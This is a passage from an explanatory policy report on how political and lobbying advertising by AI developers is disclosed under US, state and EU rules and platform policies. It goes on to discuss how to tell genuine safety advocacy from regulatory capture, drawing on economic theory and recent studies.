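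In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election spending rules, filed a complaint against Think Big and American Mission, Leading the Future's two affiliates. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes the complaint, which accuses them of paying suppliers through shell companies to hide how they spend their money. The case is pending, and the FEC cannot decide whether the accusation is true because it lacks a quorum.

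The table sums up the federal rules for the two versions of the campaign.

| Record | Ads in the developer's name | Ads through a 501(c)(4) group | When the public can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying report | A small part of the cost, or all of it under the tax definition | Nothing, if the group has no lobbyists | Within 20 days of the end of the quarter |
| Tax return | Nothing, because the return is confidential | Total spending and the size of large gifts, without donors' names | Up to 22 months after the ads |
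| Television station files | Developer's name, directors, prices and dates | Group's name, directors, prices and dates | Almost immediately |
| Election report, if the ads qualify | Developer's name and spending | Group's name and spending, and only donors who gave for such ads | Within 24 hours |

### State rules

Some states require more disclosure than federal law does. In California, a sponsor that pays $5,000 or more in a quarter to urge people to contact state legislators about a bill must file a lobbying report, even if it has no lobbyists. The rules in other states are less clear. According to the Wiley lawyers, whether a group has to register in Indiana can depend on the content of its advertising.

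California's strictest disclosure rules apply to ballot measures. Ads for or against a measure must name the committee that paid and its three largest contributors of $50,000 or more. Committees must report contributions of $5,000 or more within ten business days, and contributions of $1,000 or more within 24 hours during the last 90 days before the election. If the developer gave its $5 million to a ballot committee, voters would see its name on the ads.

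A company that routes ad money through a nonprofit may still be identified as the source. In 2012 an Arizona nonprofit gave $11 million to a California committee that opposed a tax increase and supported limits on unions' political spending. State officials went to court to find the source and learned that the money had passed through two other groups. California then passed a law that generally requires nonprofits to name the donors behind large contributions to campaigns in the state. Federal law has no equivalent requirement for ads about a bill.

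### Why courts accept disclosure more readily than limits

The Supreme Court first ruled on lobbying disclosure in *United States v. Harriss* (1954), which concerned a 1946 law worded so broadly that it might have covered almost anyone who tried to influence Congress. The Court upheld the law by five votes to three, but read it as covering only direct communication with members of Congress. It said legislators were entitled to know "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much."

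*Harriss* doesn't clearly bar Congress from requiring reports on grassroots lobbying, though people often cite it as a reason Congress can't. The Court counted "an artificially stimulated letter campaign" among the direct pressures on Congress. A court could use that phrase to defend a rule covering ads like the imaginary developer's, which are meant to generate calls and letters.

*First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) settled that companies may pay for policy advertising. Massachusetts had barred businesses from spending money on most ballot measures that did not materially affect them, and several banks and other companies wanted to campaign against a proposed income tax. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, five to four. It added that a state could require advertisers to identify themselves so that people could evaluate their arguments.

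The Court took the same approach to elections in *Citizens United* (2010). The Brennan Center (2026), a policy institute that favours stricter campaign finance rules, notes that the Court struck down limits on independent corporate spending by five votes to four but upheld disclosure by eight to one. It quotes the Court as saying that disclosure lets voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages".

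U.S. courts review disclosure rules less strictly than spending limits because a disclosure rule requires a sponsor to identify itself but doesn't limit how much it can publish. The government must show a substantial connection between the rule and an important public interest. In 2021 the Supreme Court added that such rules must be narrowly tailored. It struck down California's requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors, partly because the state rarely used the lists to investigate fraud.

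A law on grassroots lobbying would have to pass this test. The Congressional Research Service's *Grassroots Lobbying* concluded that a carefully written law might survive a general challenge, but that a group could still win an exemption by showing a reasonable probability of harassment or reprisals. A rule limited to large sponsors of expensive ads would be much easier to defend than one that required groups to report the name of everyone who gave them $50.

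### The European Union's rules

The EU has a much broader law, Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025. Its definition of political advertising includes paid messages "liable and designed to influence" a legislative or regulatory process, as well as those about elections and referendums. If the American developer took its $5 million to Europe to campaign for changes to the EU's AI Act, its ads would clearly be covered. Each would need a label with:

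- a statement that it is a political advertisement
- the sponsor's name, and that of any entity that ultimately controls the sponsor
- the legislation it concerns
- whether the sponsor used targeting
- a link to a fuller notice

The notice must list the amounts spent and identify whether the money came from public or private sources, and from inside or outside the EU. Publishers must keep the notice for seven years. The regulation provides for a European repository of online political ads that researchers can search in one place. Sponsors may target people online only with their explicit consent, and may not profile them by sensitive characteristics such as political opinions. Fines for serious violations can reach 6% of annual turnover.

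These rules would require far more disclosure than American law, but they might still leave some donors unnamed. If the developer funded an independent association in Brussels, it would not control the sponsor, so its name might not appear on the label. The definition also excludes purely commercial messages. A film about AI's benefits for medicine would probably need no label unless its content or timing clearly connected it to legislation.

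The EU's lobbying register, unlike the American Act, also counts communication campaigns and grassroots initiatives as lobbying. Registration is voluntary in theory, though lobbyists need it for many meetings with senior officials. A registered developer would include its European campaign in an annual estimate of its lobbying costs.

Google and Meta, the two largest sellers of online advertising, responded to the regulation by deciding to stop carrying political ads in the EU. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop before the rules applied. Meta announced its own ban in July 2025, which also covered ads on social issues. Google complained that the definition of political advertising was so broad that it could cover ads on an extremely wide range of subjects, and Meta called the requirements unworkable.

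Google and Meta's objection has some merit, because a platform has to sort millions of ads and risks a large fine if it mistakes a charity's appeal about clean air for a commercial ad. But both companies had already run political ad archives for years, so they could have done much of the work. Europeans now see fewer political ads on Google and Meta, and sponsors have a reason to use other channels, such as newspapers, newsletters and influencers. Political ads must carry labels there too, but violations are harder to spot than in a central archive.

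### Platform rules and paid influencers

In the United States, platforms largely determine what the public can learn about online ads. Meta requires advertisers on political and social issues to verify their identity and state who paid. It keeps the ads in a public library for seven years and gives ranges for their spending and audience size. For a group such as American Edge, the library shows the group's name but not its donors.

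Google reports US political spending in detail mainly for ads that feature candidates, officeholders, parties or state ballot measures. An ad that discussed an AI bill but named no politician could fall outside these reports. Platforms can also change their rules on political ads at any time. Twitter banned political ads in 2019 and allowed them again in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company.

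ChatGPT now carries advertising, but the imaginary campaign could not appear there. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, ban ads that advocate for or against public policy, including "legislative or regulatory matters". The ban also covers the pages that ads link to, so an otherwise acceptable ad could not link to a petition. OpenAI also keeps all ads away from conversations about political advocacy or persuasion. It describes the ban as current policy and says the list of permitted categories may change.

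A ban on political ads is sensible for a company with its own interest in AI legislation, because otherwise it would have to decide whether to carry ads that attacked its position. But such a ban covers only the ads a platform sells to others. Facebook's 2015 campaign for Free Basics relied partly on a message that Facebook showed to its own users, which a ban would not by itself have prevented.

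The largest gap in online disclosure concerns paid influencers. Semafor's *Senate Democrat's new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers* reports that the Federal Trade Commission regularly acts against unlabelled product endorsements on social media, but that political videos are the responsibility of the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Campaign Legal Center (2025) asked the FEC to require a notice on political posts that influencers are paid to make or promote. The FEC lost its quorum before the petition arrived, so it has been unable to adopt such a rule. Even if the FEC adopted one, a post praising a national AI standard might not count as election advertising.

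### Whether labels work

A label can help only readers who notice it. In an experiment published in 2016, Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people an online advertisement written like a news article, and fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. People were more likely to recognise it if the label was in the middle or at the bottom of the page, or used a plain word such as "advertising".

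Michelle Amazeen and colleagues ran a more relevant test, published in the journal *npj Climate Action* in 2025. They used a real ExxonMobil advertorial from The New York Times and tried two remedies, a disclosure label and a short warning that people read beforehand. The label helped people recognise the article as an ad, and the warning helped them resist its message. A regulator can require labels fairly easily but could hardly require a warning against every misleading ad.

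People watching a television commercial already know it is an ad, and the main thing they don't know is who the donors are. In a 2015 study of election ads, Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler tested the effect of giving people that information. An attack ad from an unknown group was more persuasive than the same attack from a candidate, but the advantage disappeared when people also read news coverage about the group's donors. This is good evidence that groups benefit from keeping their donors anonymous, though the experiment did not test ads about legislation.

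Knowing who is behind a proposal can also help people who know little about the proposal. In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated, competing measures on car insurance. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed voters as they left the polls and found that those who knew little about the measures, but knew what the insurance industry wanted, voted much like well-informed voters. Those who knew neither the measures nor the industry's position voted differently. Lupia did not assign this knowledge at random, so other differences between voters may explain part of the result.

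The insurance industry's position was a useful clue because its interests were fairly obvious. An AI developer's name on an ad that asks for regulation is harder to interpret. Some viewers will assume that any rule a company supports must be weak, and others will admire the company for accepting limits. Knowing who paid would help them, but they would still need to know what the bill says.

### Proposals for reform

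Several bills in Congress would require more disclosure of who pays for political advertising. The most ambitious is the DISCLOSE Act, which its sponsor, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, summarises in *The DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026). Organisations that spend more than $10,000 on elections or judicial nominations would have to name everyone who gave them more than $10,000, and could not hide a donor by passing money through other groups. Ads would have to name their top funders. The rules on notices in ads would also cover online ads and ads that promote or attack a candidate without mentioning voting.

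The bill lets a group pay for its election spending from a separate fund and name only the donors to that fund. This protects the privacy of people who support the group's other work, but money restricted to policy advertising could also stay outside the fund. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action carried such a restriction, so the public might not know about them if the company hadn't announced them voluntarily.

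A narrower bill from September would require super PAC ads to name the three largest donors of $5,000 or more and state how much each gave, according to Congresswoman Marcy Kaptur's *Kaptur, Mullin Introduce the Sunlight on SuperPACs Act to Empower Voters* (2026). Ads run by Leading the Future itself would have named Andreessen, Horowitz or the Brockmans. But its affiliates ran most of the ads with money from Leading the Future, and a rule that covered only direct donors would make those ads name the super PAC instead.

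Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules too, along with better enforcement of the requirement that outside groups act independently of candidates. It considers both partial remedies, and ultimately wants to overturn the legal framework that lets companies and the very rich spend unlimited amounts on elections. That would take a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court reversal, so it is much less likely to happen soon than stronger disclosure rules.

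None of these proposals would do much about the imaginary $5 million campaign, because they are designed for elections. The Honest Ads Act, which the Brennan Center also supports, would help with the online part by requiring large platforms to keep public files on ads about national legislative issues, much as television stations already do. The most direct remedy would be to amend the Lobbying Disclosure Act to require sponsors to report large payments for grassroots lobbying, and the main donors behind them, every quarter.

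In 2007, a Senate ethics bill would have made firms report large payments for stimulating grassroots lobbying, but senators voted 55 to 43 to remove the provision. Hoersting and Smith (2009) argued against such rules on the grounds that grassroots lobbying is communication between citizens, which reduces the relative influence of professional lobbyists, and that reporting it does nothing about the money lobbyists give to politicians. Their argument describes neighbours who organise a letter-writing campaign well, but it fits less well when a company spends $5 million on television advertising to generate telephone calls.

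### The risk of retaliation

The most serious objection to naming donors is that it exposes them to retaliation. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, whose members had lost jobs and faced violence when their names became known. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the group could keep the list private. Some people who gave money to the campaign for California's 2008 ban on same-sex marriage reported threats and boycotts after opponents published their names and addresses.

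High disclosure thresholds would avoid most of this harm. Someone who gives $100 to a group because they worry about AI and children has little influence over its ads, so publishing their name would tell viewers almost nothing. A company that gives $5 million may have shaped the whole campaign. It also has lawyers and security staff, and its customers may reasonably want to know what it is asking Congress to do.

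Large companies can still suffer official retaliation. A developer that advertises against a president's AI policy might worry about its government contracts or export licences. Secrecy would protect it only slightly if it has already taken the same position in public, as Anthropic and OpenAI often do. Secrecy would matter more to a company that wanted to oppose the administration without saying so, but viewers would also learn the most from seeing that company's name. A law could let such a donor apply for an exemption on evidence of a real threat, as the courts already allow for small political parties, while still requiring other sponsors to be named.

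## How to tell advocacy for safety from regulatory capture

A reader who knows the sponsor of an advertisement still has to judge whether the law it promotes would protect the public, the sponsor or both. The 2009 Tobacco Control Act probably protected both. Economists have worked on this problem since the early 1970s, at first mostly by studying industries such as oil, trucking and airlines.

### Why an industry might want regulation

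In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry may want money from the government, control over the entry of new competitors, help against substitute products, or price-fixing. Control over entry can be worth more to it than money. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, and Stigler reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased refiners just as much, but a cash subsidy would have attracted new refiners, who would have claimed a share of it.

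One of Stigler's tests concerned trucks, which were taking freight from the railways around 1930. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, weight limits on four-wheeled trucks tended to be looser where railway hauls were long, since trucks competed poorly over long distances. They also tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and where roads were good. A legislature that only wanted to protect its roads would also have set looser limits where roads were good, and Stigler attributed that pattern to public concern about highway damage.

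Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though people now associate the idea with him. An essay in ProMarket, which is published by a research centre named after Stigler, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by Bruce Yandle, gave a central part to people who want a rule for moral reasons, whom Stigler had said little about. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s and expected businesses to welcome his efforts to cut costs, but some were afraid he would succeed. He explained their fear by comparing it to support for the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of alcohol, and bootleggers supported them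 because their legal competitors had to close. In the AI debate, safety campaigners would be the Baptists, and a frontier developer that asks for rules would be the suspected bootlegger.

Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), added that bootleggers care more about the details of a rule than its principle. They like a ban on Sunday liquor sales but would oppose a ban on Sunday drinking. His best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which made new coal-fired power stations install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because the rule removed their coal's main disadvantage. Yandle's warning signs include exemptions for existing plants and rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result.

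### What a $20 million rule does to two companies

A company can profit from a rule it has to obey if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. For illustration, suppose a law requires AI developers to test their models and hire outside evaluators, which costs each company $20 million a year regardless of size. One developer has revenue of $500 million and another has $20 billion, and each normally has a 10% profit margin.

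| | Smaller company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $500 million | $20 billion |
| Cost of the rule as a share of revenue | 4% | 0.1% |
| Profit without the rule | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Profit if the rule covers both | $30 million | $1.98 billion |
| Profit if the rule exempts companies below $1 billion | $50 million | $1.98 billion |

If the law covers both companies, the smaller one loses 40% of its profit and the larger one loses 1%, or $20 million. The larger company gains overall only if enough customers leave its rival. At its usual margin, it would need $200 million of new sales to break even, which is 40% of everything the smaller company sells. Extra sales of an existing model may be more profitable, and if the company kept 40 cents of each extra dollar, $50 million would be enough. The law therefore protects the larger company if it makes the smaller one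 close, raise its prices sharply or fall behind on its product, and otherwise only costs both companies money.

With a coverage threshold of $1 billion, the smaller company pays nothing and the larger one still pays $20 million, so any advantage goes to the smaller company. Legislators sometimes favour small firms in this way. Stigler found that under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%.

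The threshold has two drawbacks. A company that grows past $1 billion in sales suddenly owes $20 million and needs another $200 million of sales to earn it back, so it may prefer to stay just below the threshold. Phasing in the duties would reduce this problem. The threshold also exempts small companies whose models may be just as dangerous, which is harder to fix.

Exempting small companies also does nothing about rivalry between large ones. Suppose two developers each have $20 billion in revenue, and one already does all the testing a law requires. The law would cost that company nothing and its rival $20 million, but this is a thousandth of the rival's revenue and would hardly change which of them wins. To hold back another giant, a leading developer would need a far more expensive rule, such as a long compulsory wait before each release. It is therefore more reasonable to suspect a company's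 motives when it proposes limits on the pace of development than when it proposes reporting duties.

The arithmetic leaves out the benefit to the public, which may be worth some loss of competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes two such trade-offs that the economist Sam Peltzman identified. Established drug companies can afford the required trials much more easily than small innovators can, but few people would conclude that drug companies should stop testing drugs. Similarly, the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business.

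### A stricter standard of proof

If the larger company had campaigned for the $20 million rule and the smaller one then closed, many economists would have called it capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider that judgement much too quick. For them, it counts as capture only if the industry shifts regulation in its own favour deliberately, and does so consistently or repeatedly. Anyone who alleges it should:

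- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change

Stigler recommended inferring a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss reject this because almost any law makes somebody better off. They criticise two economists, Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas, who found that American workplace safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and called the result "predation". The finding would be the same if Congress had only wanted safer factories and cleaner air.

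Documents can also mislead. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. He wrote that the commission satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision while its supervision was almost entirely nominal. As Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter shows only what one interested observer expected, although scholars have long quoted it as proof of capture. Philip Morris's papers are better evidence because they record what the company did, including the wording it gave to members of Congress.

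New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this an exceptionally demanding standard, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss concede that the proof is incomplete even in their best case, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which did not admit a single new major airline between its creation in 1938 and 1971. Their standard is more useful to a historian than to a legislator who has to vote soon. Nobody can yet apply it fully to the campaigns for a federal AI standard, because Congress has not passed one.

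Capture is "weak" if industry influence makes a rule worse but the public is still better off than with no rule. It is "strong" if the public would be better off with no rule or a complete replacement. The sensible response to weak capture is to amend the rule.

They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which an industry gets regulation weakened or removed. They think most discussion of capture in recent decades has been about this kind. One of their examples is preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s, when federal banking agencies overrode state mortgage laws for the banks they supervised. In AI policy, people usually accuse a company of capture when it asks for rules, but a campaign to displace state laws without an adequate replacement could fit the definition just as well.

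An accusation of regulatory capture can itself be a lobbying tactic. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses its title to describe industries that complain of capture to avoid regulation.

### What researchers have found about AI

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three features of AI that make capture more likely: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. There is much less evidence that capture has actually happened.

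The most informative research is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with American and European experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They each saw a list of channels of influence and chose the ones they thought mattered most in AI policy.

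| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with policymakers |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research and the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Publicising good uses of AI while withholding details of models |
| Status | 7 | Treating only people who build AI as experts |
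| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Promising money to sympathetic candidates |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying the work of standards bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | Flooding an agency with comments |

Public relations, the category that includes advertising, came up in fewer than seven interviews. One expert mentioned a trade association's $25 million campaign about the benefits of AI, but no expert could say how well such campaigns worked. The interviews took place a year and a half before Leading the Future began, so experts might rank advertising and donations higher now.

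Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed whether companies use that influence against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model cost a billion dollars. The $20 million in the example above is indeed small by comparison. The other said that AI companies had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, which is no longer true. The third, a former congressional staffer, suspected large companies of wanting the law to require what they already did, so that competitors would have to do the same.

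Most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy had already been captured. Wei and colleagues chose them partly for convenience, and the counts show how many people mentioned a channel rather than how much it changed policy. The interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. That makes the first step in Carpenter and Moss's standard, an account of the public interest, especially hard in this field.

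*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies can use safety work against regulation. Yew and Judge argue that developers' own safety policies present tests of dangerous capabilities as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs more protection, while developers tell legislators that the science is too young to support detailed law. In 2024, for example, Anthropic's chief executive wrote of a California bill that the immaturity of the field was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that voluntary commitments then take the place of binding rules that might have been adopted. They make a similar argument about open models, whose developers have appealed to innovation to win exemptions, including one in the EU's AI Act that Google had requested.

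This argument rests on selected statements, and Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques fail to protect anyone. Both of the developers' claims may be true, since a test can be good enough to act on but too crude to write into a statute. Anthropic's later request for mandatory outside evaluation counts against its having merely stalled. But a company that really thinks the science is young should be willing to accept a general duty to test now and let a regulator set the details later. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would not have given the regulator the power to set those details.

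*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent study, sorts the industry's tactics into 27 "mechanisms" of capture and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justification for the tactics, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Birhane and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

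Their evidence can't support such a strong conclusion. It shows which tactics journalists reported, and the numbers depend heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a collection the researchers had built themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Two people labelled each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they chose no mechanism in common. They settled these disagreements by discussion, which is reasonable, but the categories were evidently hard to apply.

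Birhane and colleagues also count lobbying and public campaigns as mechanisms of capture without showing that these made any law worse, and they acknowledge that their results do not show effects on regulation. Their comparison with tobacco and oil is also limited because they took it from earlier research and did not measure those industries' conduct themselves. AI companies do use many of the same tactics as those industries, but health charities also lobby, fund research and advertise.

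### The case for companies that speak up

Developers see what a new model can do months before anyone else, so they are often the first to know about a danger. Legislatures would write worse laws if they refused to listen to them. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation in policy inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical expertise and a clearer view of the technology.

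Industry money would stay in politics even if the companies that want rules stopped advertising. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will lobby against restraint as they grow richer, partly because the people who rise to lead them tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI. If only the developers who opposed regulation advertised, legislators and voters would hear the case against it from people with inside knowledge and the case for it mostly from people without. Yandle thought that winning a regulation usually takes both moral appeals and money. If he is right, AI safety campaigners may need a rich ally with mixed motives.

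Developers are experts on their models, which is a good reason to let them advocate rules. But they aren't experts on how much power states should keep or who should pay an evaluator, so their expertise doesn't justify trusting the rules they advocate. The former congressional staffer in the interviews described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime. They mixed helpful information with points that suited the company, and listeners without their expertise would have had trouble separating the two.

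### Five tests of a proposal

According to another essay in ProMarket, society has never agreed on the warning signs of capture. The theories and earlier campaigns suggest five questions to ask about a proposal before it becomes law.

One test is whether the rule would make its sponsor spend or give up more than it already does. A developer that already spends $18 million a year on testing would pay only $2 million more under a rule requiring $20 million. Facebook's proposal for Section 230 did poorly on this test because the company already met most of the proposal's conditions. That alone doesn't make a rule bad, but the sponsor's support is then only weak evidence that it is sacrificing anything.

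**Do independent experts support the text?** Experts who take money from the sponsor are an obvious problem, but companies can also promote unpaid experts who sincerely agree with them. The most useful opinions come from people who want strict rules and have criticised the sponsor before. They should judge the wording as well as the aim, because a company seeking rules that benefit itself relies on sincere supporters who endorse the principle and neglect the details. For example, supporters of Anthropic's general position turned against its draft bill once they could read it.

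**Does the company's private lobbying match its advertising?** The two have to match in both effort and content. ExxonMobil's lobbying apparently fell short in effort, and Philip Morris's differed in content. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company that wants people to believe its advertising could publish the bill text and amendments it gives to legislators.

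**What would the rule displace?** A new safety law may look strong on its own and still leave the public worse off if it removes a stronger state law or a family's right to sue. A reader can check for this by comparing the bill with the rules that would otherwise apply, including those that states are likely to pass soon. This comparison is the best test for corrosive capture, and it requires no evidence about anyone's motives.

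**Would the sponsor accept a stricter version?** This test follows from Yandle's observation about Sunday drinking. The most revealing amendment would improve safety and remove the sponsor's private advantage. In the two-developer example, the larger company might agree to pay for the smaller one's evaluations, so the law could cover both models without driving either company out of business. A company has a reason to accept if it cares about safety, but not if it wants to weaken its rival. Refusal is weaker evidence than acceptance because some stricter rules are bad. For example, California's governor had a fair objection to the chatbot bill he vetoed in 2025, even though the industry shared it. Legislators are best placed to use this test, since they can offer the amendment and see whether the company's lobbyists try to remove it.
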